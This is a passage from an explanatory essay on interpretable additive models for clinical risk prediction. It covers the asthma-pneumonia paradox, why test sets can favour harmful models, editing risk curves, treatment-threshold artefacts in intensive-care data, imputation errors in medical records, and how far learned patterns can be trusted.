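The 1990s neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, so the additive model with pairs came close to matching the network. Logistic regression may have done worse partly because it used the experts' ranges instead of exact measurements.

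The additive model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, just as the rule learner had. Its graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain, two patterns the original team had not recognised. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier and more aggressive care. If further investigation confirmed this, they would remove or redraw both terms.

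Lengerich and colleagues later measured all three patterns in the same database, adjusting for the other recorded features. The last two columns of this table convert their figures into log-odds and into the risk for a patient who would otherwise have the average risk of 10.9%.

| Feature | Odds of death | Log-odds | Risk, starting from 10.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of chest pain | more than 30% lower | below −0.36 | under 7.9% |
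| Asthma | 20% lower | −0.22 | 8.9% |
| Chronic lung disease | 18% lower | −0.20 | 9.1% |

These shifts are modest, but the decision to admit a patient can depend on small risks. A pneumonia specialist on the project considered thresholds between 1% and 5% relevant to that decision. With a 1% threshold, a patient with a predicted risk of 1.2% would stay in hospital, but the same patient with asthma would have a predicted risk of 0.96% and go home.

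Lengerich and colleagues found that the patterns did not depend on the type of model or algorithm, so a quirk of one program is unlikely to explain them. This also supports the inference that the neural network had learned the asthma pattern. However, the 2015 and 2025 analyses both use data on patients discharged from American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, so the finding is not evidence from new patients.

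The chest pain pattern may also mean something different from what its label suggests. Where Caruana and colleagues list "history of chest pain", the 1997 paper by Cooper and colleagues lists "pleuritic chest pain", a sharp pain on breathing in that is often a symptom of the pneumonia itself. A doctor who reads "history of chest pain" will think of heart disease and find the curve alarming. But if the column recorded pleuritic pain, the pattern could mean that the pain drives people to hospital early. It is worth finding out what the column recorded before editing the curve.

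### Why a test set favours the dangerous model

Testing can even favour the wrong model. In a hypothetical hospital, the test set contains 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma and 9,000 without. All the patients with asthma receive intensive care and 5% of them die, but 20% would die without it. The other patients receive ordinary care, and 10% of them die.

The hospital compares two models. Model A has learned from the records and gives asthmatics a risk of 5%. Model B somehow has the risk that matters when deciding whom to send home, which is 20% for asthmatics. Both models give everyone else a risk of 10%.

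| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted deaths among 1,000 asthmatics | 50 | 200 |
| Actual deaths among them in the test set | 50 | 50 |
| AUC on the test set | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Deaths if all of them go home | 200 | 200 |
| AUC if all of them go home | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The AUCs are low because the models use only one feature. Model A is perfectly calibrated. Model B predicts four times as many deaths among asthmatics as actually occur and ranks patients worse than chance. Any hospital that relied on test results would choose Model A. If it then sent home everyone with a predicted risk below 6%, 150 more asthmatics would die.

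A larger test set would only make the hospital more confident in the wrong model. Testing at a second hospital would not help either if that hospital also gave asthmatics intensive care. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) analyses the problem formally for a yes-or-no treatment and a single yes-or-no feature. It shows that whether a model helps or harms depends on how it changes treatment and what the treatment does for each group, not on the model's accuracy on past data.

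In the asthma example, the hospital would at least find out afterwards, because once asthmatics started dying at home, Model A's AUC would fall from 0.53 to 0.45 and its calibration would become much worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a case with no such warning. A cancer centre wants to reduce its use of palliative radiotherapy, so it reserves the treatment for the patients a model predicts will live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. Suppose the two groups are equally large, and that with treatment 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing ones survive six months. Without treatment, only 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive that long. When the centre stops treating them, their survival rate halves, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the additional deaths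 are among patients it had already predicted were more likely to die.

The same paper shows that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start acting on it, it has not changed what happens to patients, and so it was no use for deciding on treatment. A risk model that successfully directs treatment to people in danger should start to overestimate their risk.

Model A is still a good forecaster. Caruana points out that the pneumonia model is a good one for a health insurer but needs repair before a hospital can use it for admissions. An insurer predicting how many asthmatics will die of pneumonia next year needs the 5% figure, provided that hospitals keep treating them as before. If the insurer used that figure to argue that asthmatics don't need intensive care, it would make the same mistake as the hospital. In the interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana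 claims, from experience rather than measurement, that every model trained on medical data has learned half a dozen things that are true in the data but wrong for the intended use.

### Deleting or redrawing a term

A modeller can repair the asthma error in an additive model by deleting the term or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deletion is easier to justify but may leave the predicted risk for asthmatics too low. If the invented hospital deletes the asthma term from Model A, every patient's predicted risk becomes about 9%. For asthmatics, that is better than the original 5% but less than half of the 20% risk they would face without intensive care. To reach 20%, the modeller would have to add 1.56 to the log-odds Model A originally gave asthmatics. That number can't be estimated from the hospital's records, because every asthmatic there received intensive care,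 so it has to come from other studies or a clinician's estimate.

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program that lets doctors make such repairs without writing code. The doctor selects part of a curve on the screen and can, for example, drag it up or down, level it, or replace it with a straight line between its ends. Another operation makes the selected part rise steadily while changing it as little as possible, especially at values that many patients have. In the pneumonia model, a doctor can use the program to replace the uneven curve between ages 81 and 87 with a gradual rise.

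The program has several safeguards. One panel recalculates the model's accuracy after each edit, for all patients, for those in the selected range, or for a group such as women. Another lists the features on which the affected patients differ most from everyone else, so a doctor can see, for example, that a change for the very old will affect more women than men. The program also keeps every version of the model with the doctor's reasons for the edits, and the doctor must confirm each edit before saving the result.

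Wang and colleagues describe how a physician on their team used it on a model of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was trained on data from 26,564 children to predict which of them would be treated for sepsis, with an AUC of 0.865. Its temperature curve peaked near 96°F (35.6°C). The physician saw no physiological reason why 96°F should be more dangerous than 95°F, and replaced the peak with a straight line. The curve also dipped between 103°F and 104°F, possibly because doctors were waiting to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The physician flattened this dip, worried that it would make feverish children look healthier than they were. A large hospital planned to adapt the edited model for its own use.

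### Objections to editing

Deleting a term removes only the part of an effect that the term contains. Suppose nearly all asthmatics use an inhaler, the records include inhaler use, and training has split the protective pattern between two terms, −0.12 for asthma and −0.10 for inhaler use. Deleting the asthma term leaves the −0.10 in place, so asthmatics still look safer than they are.

The pneumonia data contain such an overlap. One of the 46 features is how many of ten listed diseases a patient has, and asthma is one of the ten, so asthma affects the prediction through two features. The curve for the number of diseases rises slowly from one to three, so it may already add a little risk for asthma, and the asthma term may be lower to compensate. The asthma graph alone therefore doesn't show how asthma changes the predicted risk overall.

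Caruana's reply is to keep the suspicious feature in the data during training and remove its effect afterwards. If the modeller leaves asthma out, the inhaler term will absorb nearly the whole −0.22, and a doctor may not recognise that the inhaler curve reflects the asthma problem. With both features present, the asthma term absorbs at least part of the effect and makes the problem visible. This is good advice, but the asthma term may not absorb the whole effect. GAM Changer lists related features for the doctor to check, but it doesn't show how much of the effect each one contains. A more direct check is to compare the edited model's average prediction for asthmatics with its average for similar patients without asthma.

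People who edit a model with pair terms can deceive themselves. They can flatten the curve for a feature and move its contribution into a heat map, so the graph looks better but the predictions stay the same. Caruana calls this "cheating" and wants editing tools to detect it.

Another objection is that editing replaces evidence with opinion. The physician who levelled the dip at 103°F had a plausible explanation involving fever medicine but had not tested it. The dip might have been noise, or some children with that temperature might really have been at lower risk. Wang and colleagues evaluated their program with seven data scientists, who found it easy to use. Their evaluation did not measure whether edited models lead to better decisions or healthier patients.

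The accuracy panel cannot settle such disputes, for the same reason that the invented hospital could not choose the right model. If a doctor redraws Model A's asthma term to give 20%, the AUC on the hospital's records drops from 0.53 to 0.47 and the calibration gets worse. The panel would show this life-saving edit as damage to the model, and a foolish edit would look much the same. A fall in accuracy shows how far the edit departs from the records, but someone still has to decide whether the records or the doctor is right.

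The best defence of editing a curve is that leaving it alone is also a judgement. A hospital that uses Model A unedited for admissions has in effect assumed that asthmatics will do as well at home as in intensive care. Few doctors would agree to that if asked directly. An edit at least records who made an assumption and why, so colleagues can dispute it later. This defence is strongest for a pattern like asthma, where medical knowledge is firm and the error could kill, and much weaker for a small dip in a temperature curve.

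### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

A more fundamental objection is that the hospital has asked its model the wrong question. To decide where to treat a patient, a doctor needs two numbers: the risk in hospital and the risk at home. An ordinary clinical risk model gives neither. In the notation of van Amsterdam and colleagues, let Y₁ be the outcome if the patient receives the treatment and Y₀ the outcome if not. The records then show

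p(Y=1 | X) = π(X) · p(Y₁=1 | X) + (1 − π(X)) · p(Y₀=1 | X)

where X stands for the patient's features and π(X) is the share of such patients whom doctors treated. With the invented hospital's figures, if all asthmatics receive intensive care, the result is 5%. If 90% do, it is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20%, or 6.5%. The answer changes with the doctors' habits even though the disease and the treatment stay the same. A model that estimated the two risks separately would give 5% and 20%, and no one would need to edit it.

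In 1997 Cooper and colleagues acknowledged that their approach assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They planned to use data on patients treated in each place to predict outcomes separately for hospital and home. The 2005 study had such data, since 280 of its 686 test patients had stayed at home, but its neural network still produced one risk estimate per patient. The study used place of treatment only as an additional target during training, to help the network learn.

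The obstacle is usually the data. If every asthmatic goes to intensive care, the records contain no information about p(Y₀=1 | X) for asthmatics, and no algorithm can recover it. Caruana's example is a hospital that gives a daily baby aspirin to every patient with certain heart conditions, and so never sees what happens without it. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would be the cleanest solution, but Cooper and colleagues rejected it as unethical because some very ill people would end up at home. Even when some patients go untreated, they tend to be the ones who looked well to the doctor, often for reasons that nobody wrote down.

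Adding treatment to the model as a feature does not solve this problem. An additive model would learn one term for asthma and another for home treatment. It would learn the asthma term entirely from patients in intensive care, then apply the same reduction in risk to asthmatics at home. Its predicted risk for them would still be far too low, even though the prediction is meant to be specific to home treatment. A doctor could notice the error from the asthma term, as with the original rule.

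The two remedies work best together. Reading the curves shows which groups have a suspiciously low risk, and for those groups the hospital can look for data on untreated patients or, failing that, leave the decision to the doctor. A trial can then test the result. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues proposed one that avoids the ethical problem by randomly assigning clinicians to see the model's advice or not, then comparing how their patients do. In 2005 they cited a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving clinicians a model's predictions of mortality reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients' well-being. An overall result like that could still hide harm to a small group such as asthmatics, unless the model's curves had alerted the researchers to count them separately.

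## What patterns reveal about treatment and about medical records

The asthma term makes a pneumonia model unsafe for admissions, but it may also be evidence of how well intensive care works. Lengerich and colleagues look for such evidence in hospital data. They study the effects of treatment on risk curves, rather than trying to remove them, and ask whether doctors are treating some patients too late. Other researchers have used similar curves to find faults in medical records.

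### How a treatment threshold bends a risk curve

Doctors often decide on treatment by comparing a measurement with a round number. For example, APACHE II and SOFA, two scores for how ill an intensive-care patient is, both use a cut-off of 3.5 mg/dL for creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Round numbers are easy to remember, but the danger from failing kidneys probably increases gradually.

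An invented example shows how a badly placed treatment threshold affects medical records. Without treatment, the risk of death rises by 4 percentage points for each unit of a blood marker. A treatment with side effects keeps the risk at 16% at every level. The two risks are equal at level 4, so doctors should treat only patients above that level. The table shows the death rates in the records if doctors instead treat everyone at level 6 or above (the strict rule), or if the share they treat grows steadily between levels 4 and 8 (the loose rule).

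| Marker level | Risk untreated | Risk treated | Death rate, strict rule | Share treated, loose rule | Death rate, loose rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 16% | 12% | 0% | 12% |
| 4 | 16% | 16% | 16% | 0% | 16% |
| 5 | 20% | 16% | 20% | 25% | 19% |
| 6 | 24% | 16% | 16% | 50% | 20% |
| 7 | 28% | 16% | 16% | 75% | 19% |
| 8 | 32% | 16% | 16% | 100% | 16% |

Under the strict rule, the death rate climbs to almost 24% just below level 6 and then drops to 16%. Lengerich and colleagues call such a jump a discontinuity. Patients between levels 4 and 6 face an avoidable risk. At level 5, treatment would save four in every hundred. Under the loose rule, the death rate doesn't jump. It peaks at 20% and then falls, so the sickest patients die at the same rate as those at level 4. Lengerich and colleagues call this a non-monotonicity.

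A threshold can also be too low. If doctors started treatment at level 3, the death rate would jump at that level from 12% to 16%, because the side effects would outweigh the benefit. If they started at level 4, the death rate would rise to 16% and stay there.

Lengerich and colleagues ran eight simulations of treatment thresholds. They combined strict or loose adherence with four assumptions about the treatment, which could flatten the risk, cap it, lower the marker itself or give everyone the same benefit. Every oddity in the resulting curves was a jump or a reversal. The simulations show that thresholds can produce these shapes, but other things can too, so a jump or reversal in real data does not prove that a threshold caused it.

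### Searching for jumps and reversals

To search real data, Lengerich and colleagues train an additive model from boosted trees, with 100 rounds of resampling for the error bars, and apply two tests to each curve. The test for a jump takes a step in the curve and replaces it with a straight line between the heights on either side. It then compares how well the two versions fit the recorded outcomes:

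T = log P(Y | X, f) − log P(Y | X, f̃)

Here f is the learned curve, f̃ is the straightened version, X is the patients' features and Y is their outcomes. A large positive T is evidence for a real jump. Suppose 24 of 100 patients just below a cut die and 16 of 100 just above it, and the straightened curve predicts 22% and 18%. Then T is 0.25, so the outcomes are only 1.3 times as probable with the jump as with the straightened curve. With 2,000 patients on each side and the same death rates, the outcomes are about 160 times as probable with the jump.

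To find reversals, Lengerich and colleagues check whether the curve is rising or falling at each cut and locate the turns with changepoint detection, a method for finding where a sequence's behaviour changes. They keep only the peaks because a valley usually marks the healthy range, as it does for body temperature.

The jump test favours finding a jump if it uses the same patients as the model, because the trees place their cuts where they best fit those patients' outcomes. The paper's methods do not describe a separate set of patients for the test. The tests also do not examine whether jumps occur near round numbers more often than expected by chance. If every multiple of five counts as round, a jump at a random whole-number age has a three-in-five chance of falling within a year of a round number.

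Caruana and colleagues were more cautious about the age curve in their pneumonia model, which had small jumps at 67 and 86. They thought the first might be real, since many people in the data would have retired at about 65, which could have changed their activity, insurance and willingness to see a doctor. The second might mean that doctors treat people over 85 differently, or it might be an artifact. The researchers suggested training the model on another sample to see whether that jump persisted.

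Some turning points reflect the mix of patients in a study rather than a real threshold. Magunia, Lederer and colleagues trained an EBM on 1,039 intensive-care patients in Germany and reported that age switches from helping survival to harming it at 61 (*Machine learning identifies ICU outcome predictors in a multicenter COVID-19 cohort*, 2021). But a centred curve has to cross zero somewhere near the average patient, and the median age in the study was 63. In a hospital with older patients, the same curve would cross zero at an older age.

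### What changed in one hospital's intensive care

Lengerich and colleagues first looked at the pneumonia data from the 1980s. The risk of death rose steeply as blood urea nitrogen, a waste product the kidneys clear, went from 30 to 40 mg/dL, then levelled off until 80. Patients with creatinine above 5 mg/dL, a sign of advanced kidney failure, were less likely to die than expected from the rest of their record.

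Risk also jumped when systolic blood pressure fell below 80 mmHg, which Lengerich and colleagues take as a sign that doctors were following a threshold. But if doctors had started an effective treatment at 80, risk should have dropped among the patients below it. An upward jump would mean that the treatment did harm, or that something other than a treatment threshold caused the jump.

The main analysis compares three versions of MIMIC, a public collection of intensive-care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC-II supplied 24,509 hospitalisations, MIMIC-III 27,349 and MIMIC-IV 76,540. The three versions span about two decades, although Lengerich and colleagues say three. They place the oldest version in the early 2000s, and Hegselmann and colleagues, who also used MIMIC-IV, give its dates as 2008 to 2019. MIMIC-III is an enlarged version of MIMIC-II, so finding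 a pattern in both is not independent confirmation.

| Feature | Pattern in the risk of death | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| Blood urea nitrogen | steep rise from 20 to 35 mg/dL, then flat to 100 | faded |
| Age | upward jumps at 50, 55 and 60 | smoothed out |
| Age | higher risk from 80 | persisted |
| Sodium | risk falls above 150 mEq/L | persisted |
| Creatinine | highest risk at 3–5 mg/dL, lower above that | grew between MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV |

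Lengerich and colleagues credit better treatment for the effects that faded, but the urea nitrogen effect could have faded because the models contain different features. They kept every feature available in at least two of the three versions, so one model may lack a feature that the others have, and they report the change in creatinine only from MIMIC-III to MIMIC-IV. If the MIMIC-II model had no creatinine term, its urea nitrogen curve would have reflected all the kidney risk that is split between the urea nitrogen and creatinine curves in the later models, so it would have been steeper than the later curves even if treatment had never changed.

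The sodium pattern is the most persistent. Risk rises on both sides of the healthy range of 135 to 145 mEq/L, but it starts to fall above 150, and patients above 155 have a lower risk than patients at 145. Treatment records in MIMIC-IV show that doctors give more water and electrolytes once sodium reaches about 150. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that doctors treat severe cases aggressively and mild ones too little. If a model that had learned this curve were used to guide care, it could direct treatment away from the patients who need it most.

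If a treatment changes at the same point as the risk, that is better evidence of the treatment's effect than a round number alone, but other explanations remain possible. Doctors sometimes deliberately raise sodium, often to between 145 and 155, to reduce swelling in an injured brain. These patients are at high risk for reasons other than their sodium, and they could raise the risk curve just below the sodium level where it turns down.

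### Would earlier kidney treatment save lives?

The creatinine pattern leads to the most specific proposal. In MIMIC-IV, use of continuous kidney replacement therapy, in which a machine filters the blood around the clock, rises sharply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6 mg/dL. Lengerich and colleagues infer that this therapy and the closer monitoring that comes with it have made patients with the highest creatinine safer than those with moderate levels. They suggest that using the therapy more widely could save patients with lower creatinine, perhaps between 2.0 and 4.5 mg/dL.

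The two curves are not entirely consistent. If the therapy were responsible, its increased use at 3 should lower the risk just above 3, but the risk is highest there.

Researchers had already tested something close to the proposal in randomised trials, which Lengerich and colleagues do not cite. The largest, STARRT-AKI, enrolled critically ill patients who had a sudden loss of kidney function (acute kidney injury) but no urgent need for kidney replacement therapy. *Trajectories of fluid management after the initiation of renal replacement therapy* explains that one group started the therapy within 12 hours, while the other waited until an urgent need arose or, after 72 hours, until their doctors thought it right.

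*A Bayesian reanalysis of the Standard versus Accelerated Initiation of Renal-Replacement Therapy* covers all 2,927 patients in the trial, from 168 centres in 15 countries. Death rates at 90 days differed by 0.13 percentage points between the accelerated and standard groups, with a 95% credible interval from −3.30 to +3.40. According to *Recent developments in acute kidney injury*, about 40% of the patients who waited never needed the therapy, and there were signs that more of those who started early remained on dialysis. Waiting too long is also dangerous, according to the same review.

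Other trials give a more mixed picture. *Accelerated versus standard initiation of renal replacement therapy for critically ill patients* pools ten trials with 4,753 patients. The overall odds ratio for death is 0.96 (0.85 to 1.07), so starting early made no clear difference. But deaths were lower with an early start among surgical patients and among those who received continuous therapy, the form in the MIMIC-IV curve. *Renal Replacement Techniques in Septic Shock* describes two 2016 trials with different results. ELAIN, with 231 mostly surgical patients at one centre, found that starting early saved lives, while AKIKI, with 620 mostly medical patients at several centres, found no difference.

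These trials are only an approximate test, because they selected patients by stage of kidney injury rather than by creatinine level. The STARRT-AKI interval is also consistent with a benefit, or a harm, of about three deaths per hundred patients. Even so, if starting the therapy earlier saved as many lives as the curve seems to suggest, trials of this size would probably have shown it.

Chronic dialysis is the most important of several other possible explanations for a peak at moderate creatinine. People whose kidneys failed years ago often have very high creatinine between sessions but are stable, whereas someone whose creatinine has just reached 4 may have organs failing one after another. *Outcomes of Chronic Hemodialysis Patients in the Intensive Care Unit* (Chan and Ostermann, 2013) reports that chronic dialysis patients do better in intensive care than patients who need dialysis for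 acute kidney injury, but worse than patients with working kidneys.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 40% of intensive-care patients with acute kidney injury die, compared with 15% of those on chronic dialysis, and that creatinine level makes no difference within either group. If 10% of the patients with moderate creatinine are on chronic dialysis and the rest have acute kidney injury, the death rate is 37.5%. If the split among patients with very high creatinine is 60% and 40%, the death rate is 25%. Risk falls as creatinine rises, although nobody has received better treatment.

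Chronic dialysis patients are rare in intensive care overall. Hutchison, Crowe and colleagues (2007), in *Case mix, outcome and activity for patients admitted to intensive care units*, counted 3,420 of them, or 1.3% of admissions, in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The same share of MIMIC-IV would be about 1,000 hospitalisations, most of them probably at the high end of the creatinine curve, where there are few other patients. Some would also appear in the treatment curve. Allegretti, Steele and colleagues (2013), in *Continuous renal replacement therapy outcomes in acute kidney injury*, studied 863 patients on the continuous therapy at one hospital, including people whose kidneys had failed before admission.

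In their methods, Lengerich and colleagues do not mention removing chronic dialysis patients. Magunia and colleagues did remove them before modelling which COVID-19 patients would need kidney replacement therapy. Repeating the MIMIC-IV analysis without chronic dialysis patients would be an easy first check, and if the peak disappeared, there would be little reason to plan a trial around it.

Differences in muscle mass are another possible cause. Muscles produce creatinine, so a patient with little muscle and a reading of 3 can have kidneys as bad as those of a muscular patient with a reading of 6. A high reading is then partly a sign of strength. Selection into intensive care could have the same effect. Some patients with very high creatinine may be there only because they need dialysis, while a patient with moderate creatinine is more likely to be there because the heart or lungs are failing.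 An additive model adjusts for these differences only as far as the recorded features capture them.

Lengerich and colleagues concede that intensive-care data may not represent other settings, that some jumps may reflect sparse data, and that treatment can make people with chronic kidney disease look safer than they are. They rely on resampling, which can reveal the sparse regions but not a mixture of two kinds of patient.

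They also say that only prospective studies can establish that thresholds cause the extra deaths. For creatinine, such a study would have to exclude people on chronic dialysis, choose patients by their creatinine level and randomly assign them to usual care or earlier treatment. Earlier treatment would need to reduce deaths without leaving many more survivors dependent on dialysis.

### Heart rates of zero

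Faults in the records are easier to confirm than faults in treatment, because researchers can check the data. In the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, the curve for heart rate was high at very low and very high rates but strangely flat in between. They found that 91% of the patients had a recorded heart rate of 0, and that none had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The people who compiled the data seem to have treated any rate in that range as normal and entered 0, the same code they used for missing measurements. Researchers had worked with these data since the 1990s without noticing the problem.

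*Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) shows how recording most healthy heart rates as 0 affects predictions. The paper's EBM subtracts 0.04 from the log-odds of death for a recorded rate of 0 and adds 0.22 for rates between 38 and 125, where it has no data. If another hospital entered real heart rates, the model would overestimate the odds of death by 30% for a patient with a normal pulse of 75. A predicted risk of 10% would become 12.6%.

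A test set from the same database cannot expose this error, because it contains no heart rates in the gap either. Most other methods fill a gap by interpolating between the extremes on either side, so they would probably make the same mistake, and nobody would see it in a black-box model.

Caruana and colleagues were not sure what risk a model should predict where it has no data. Chen and colleagues propose assigning the whole gap, from 38 to 125, the same risk as at 0, since nearly everyone with a normal heart rate is recorded there. This assumes that risk does not vary within the gap, which is unlikely to be exactly true but is much closer to the truth than the unedited curve.

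### Averages in place of missing values

Chang and colleagues found a sharp drop in risk at a single value of the PF ratio, the measure of lung function. Mean imputation, which fills gaps in the data with the average, caused the drop. Chen and colleagues examined the same kind of drop in MIMIC-II, where it occurs at about 323. Doctors had not measured the ratio in 60% of patients, often because a simple look at the patient's fingertip suggested that oxygen levels were fine. Imputation assigned all of these patients the average ratio of the other 40%, which was 323.6.

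The drop hardly affects the model's accuracy, because the low prediction is right for most of the patients who have that value in the data. It is wrong for a patient whose measured ratio is 323, who has poor lungs but gets the same prediction as patients whose lungs caused no concern. Editing the curve cannot fix this, because it has only one height at 323 and the two groups need different ones. Chen and colleagues recommend going back to the data and giving missing values a separate code, such as −1.

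A very different program produced the same drop, because the fault is in the data. Mueller, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *GAMformer*, trained a neural network on artificial tables so that it could produce the curves of an additive model for a new table in one step. Its curve for MIMIC-II falls sharply at a ratio of about 325, and they also attribute this to mean imputation.

More sophisticated imputation can make things worse. Chen and colleagues tried MissForest, which uses a random forest to predict each missing value from the patient's other features, and a method that copies the values of similar patients. Both methods learn only from patients whose ratio doctors chose to measure. These patients tend to be sicker, so the methods gave healthy patients ratios that were too low and spread over a wide range instead of concentrated at one point. This lowered the predicted risk for truly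 ill patients with ratios anywhere between 0 and 800, without an obvious drop that would reveal the error.

Chen and colleagues assume that the missing ratios were really near 1,000, which is too high. A healthy person breathing ordinary air has a ratio of about 480 (an oxygen pressure of 100 mmHg in the blood divided by 0.21, the share of oxygen in air). Ratios of 1,000 in the data are probably recording errors, perhaps from a mismatched blood sample and oxygen setting. But the main point does not depend on that number. When they drew separate curves for measured and imputed values, patients whose ratios MissForest had imputed had a much lower risk than patients with the same measured ratio.

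They also automated the search for missing values that had been filled in with the mean. Filling them in this way does not change a feature's mean, so the program checks for a spike there. It calculates how sharply each curve bends at every point, marks roughly the most extreme 5% as outliers, and flags the feature if the point at its mean is one of them. It flagged four of 13 continuous features in MIMIC-II, including heart rate, where the spike was too small for the researchers to have noticed by eye.

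### Why a measurement is missing

To find out why values were missing, Chen and colleagues trained EBMs to predict which MIMIC-II patients lacked a given measurement. The AUC was above 0.84 for seven of nine features and about 0.98 for sodium. The strongest predictor of a missing sodium value was a missing bilirubin value, which added 0.93 to the log-odds. The reverse did not hold, and missing bilirubin was much harder to predict (AUC 0.73). This is because hospitals order blood tests in panels. A comprehensive panel includes both measurements and a basic panel only sodium, so a patient with a bilirubin result nearly always has a sodium result too.

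In another pattern, patients with a body temperature between 36°C and 37.5°C were more likely to have no urea result, probably because doctors saw less reason to order a blood test for someone without a fever.

If values were missing by chance, the patients without them would be average, and the "missing" bin of a centred curve would have a height of about zero. Chen and colleagues turned this into a statistical test and tried it on artificial gaps in the age column. When the gaps were random, the test gave a false alarm in 0.5% to 8% of the datasets. When the gaps depended on other features, it detected this in about 90% of the datasets, compared with 100% for Little's test, the standard method. Unlike Little's test, the curve also shows whether the patients with missing values are at higher or lower risk.

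American birth records show why it helps to record the reason a value is missing. In 2013, about 10% of records came from areas that still used an older birth certificate, which had no field for the father's education. Infants in those records had a slightly lower risk of death than average. When the certificate had the field but the father declined to answer, the risk was slightly higher than average. A dataset that gave both groups the same "missing" code would hide these opposite patterns, and the lower-risk pattern would change as more areas adopted the new certificate.

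Clinicians surveyed for *Handling missing values in clinical machine learning* (2024) also preferred to rely on measured values, and the paper recommends models that can handle missing values without filling them in.

Reading a model's curves can also reveal changes in how a hospital measures things. The team that edited the intensive-care readmission model of Hegselmann and colleagues spent four hours going through its 85 curves and heat maps. From the distribution of a blood-clotting test, the team realised that the hospital had changed its procedure for the test in 2019. The model had learned from the older data that certain long clotting times were safe, which would not hold for future patients. The team removed 18 terms, including all five clotting curves. It also noticed that it tended to make up explanations for curves without clear evidence, which is a good reason to check a suspected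 fault against the records, as the team could with the clotting test.

### Maternal height and difficult births

In *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes*, Bosschieter, Xu and colleagues (2023) used EBMs to study four complications of pregnancy in the records of 158,629 births at 20 hospitals in the north-western United States. One was shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulder gets stuck behind the mother's pelvic bone. It happened in 2,794 (3.4%) of the 82,889 births in that part of the analysis.

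The baby's weight contributed most to the predictions, as obstetricians would expect. The mother's height came second, although doctors do not usually consider it a major risk factor. Taller women had a lower risk. Bosschieter and colleagues suggest that they may have wider pelvises on average, but point out that height is also associated with social and economic background. They propose measuring the pelvis more accurately as a possible next step.

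The model had an AUC of 0.744 at hospitals that had supplied none of its training data. Testing at new hospitals is a strong check of the predictions, but it does not separately check the height curve. Logistic regression did almost as well, at 0.742, so a simpler readable model might also have revealed the importance of height. The ranking also depends on the baby's actual weight, which doctors can only estimate before the birth.

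Bosschieter and colleagues filled gaps in continuous features with the average, a practice that Chen and colleagues warn about. The model therefore treats a woman with no recorded height as having average height. This is unlikely to explain a trend across the whole range of heights, but it could distort the curve near the average.

Their stillbirth model has a pattern similar to the asthma one. Chronic high blood pressure ranked only 20th of 29 features, which surprised them. They suspect that doctors watch women with this condition more closely and deliver their babies earlier. If so, the low ranking is a sign that the extra care works, and a hospital that relaxed that care because of the ranking would put babies at risk.

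## When a learned pattern can be believed

A doctor who sees chronic high blood pressure near the bottom of the stillbirth model's ranking could doubt that placement for three reasons. The graph might not match what the model calculates. Another model that predicts stillbirths equally well might rank high blood pressure near the top. Or the ranking might describe the records correctly without showing what high blood pressure does to a pregnancy. These are problems of faithfulness, stability and causality, and a transparent model solves only the first.

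### Checking a graph against the model

Faithfulness is easy to check in an additive model. If two patients differ only in age, subtracting one's predicted log-odds from the other's cancels the baseline and all the other curves, so the result must equal the difference in height between their two points on the age curve. In *NODE-GAM*, Chang and colleagues use this subtraction to recover the curves of any additive model without pair terms. The method fails when there are pair terms, because changing a patient's age also changes the contribution of every pair term that includes age.

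A post hoc explanation has no equally simple check. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) point out in *To explain or not to explain?* that an approximation of a black box may not use the same features as the black box.

### Equal predictions from different curves

Stability is harder because features overlap. Suppose a hospital records diabetes and diabetes medicine as separate features, and every patient with diabetes takes the medicine and nobody else does. Patients with diabetes have log-odds of death 0.6 higher than otherwise similar patients. A model can divide that 0.6 between the two features in any way. The last two columns of the table show the predicted risk for patients who would otherwise have a risk of 10%.

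| Model | Diabetes adds | Medicine adds | Risk with both | Risk with diabetes but no medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.6 | 0 | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| B | +0.3 | +0.3 | 16.8% | 13.0% |
| C | 0 | +0.6 | 16.8% | 10.0% |
| D | +1.6 | −1.0 | 16.8% | 35.5% |

The four models give every patient in the data the same risk, so they have the same AUC and calibration on any test set where the two columns agree. Their predictions differ only for a patient who has stopped taking the medicine, and the records contain no such patient. Error bars may not reveal the problem either, because the two columns agree in every resample of the patients. An algorithm that always splits the effect evenly between them will produce Model B each time, with narrow error bars.

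*Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar experiment with neural additive models, which use a small neural network for each curve. The outcome was equal to one feature, and a second feature was an exact copy of the first. The trained models used both. When the researchers added a penalty for correlated curves, each model used one feature or the other, but was no more likely to use the right one. When the features had a correlation of 0.9 instead of being identical, the penalised models used the true feature more often, because the patients for whom the features differed provided some evidence of which one was right.

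### Concurvity

Features can overlap in this way even if their ordinary correlation is zero. Concurvity means that some set of curves, not all of them flat, cancels out for every patient:

c + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₚ(xₚ) = 0

If curves for different columns cancel each other out, adding any multiple of them to a fitted model changes its graphs but not its predictions. For example, a table might record both a patient's temperature and its distance from 37°C. If high and low temperatures are equally common, the two columns have no linear correlation, yet a V-shaped curve for temperature can give exactly the same values as a straight line for distance. In a simulation of this kind by Siems and colleagues, the contributions of the two learned curves had a correlation of 0.92. With a penalty on this correlation, it fell to −0.03 and the predictions were almost as accurate.

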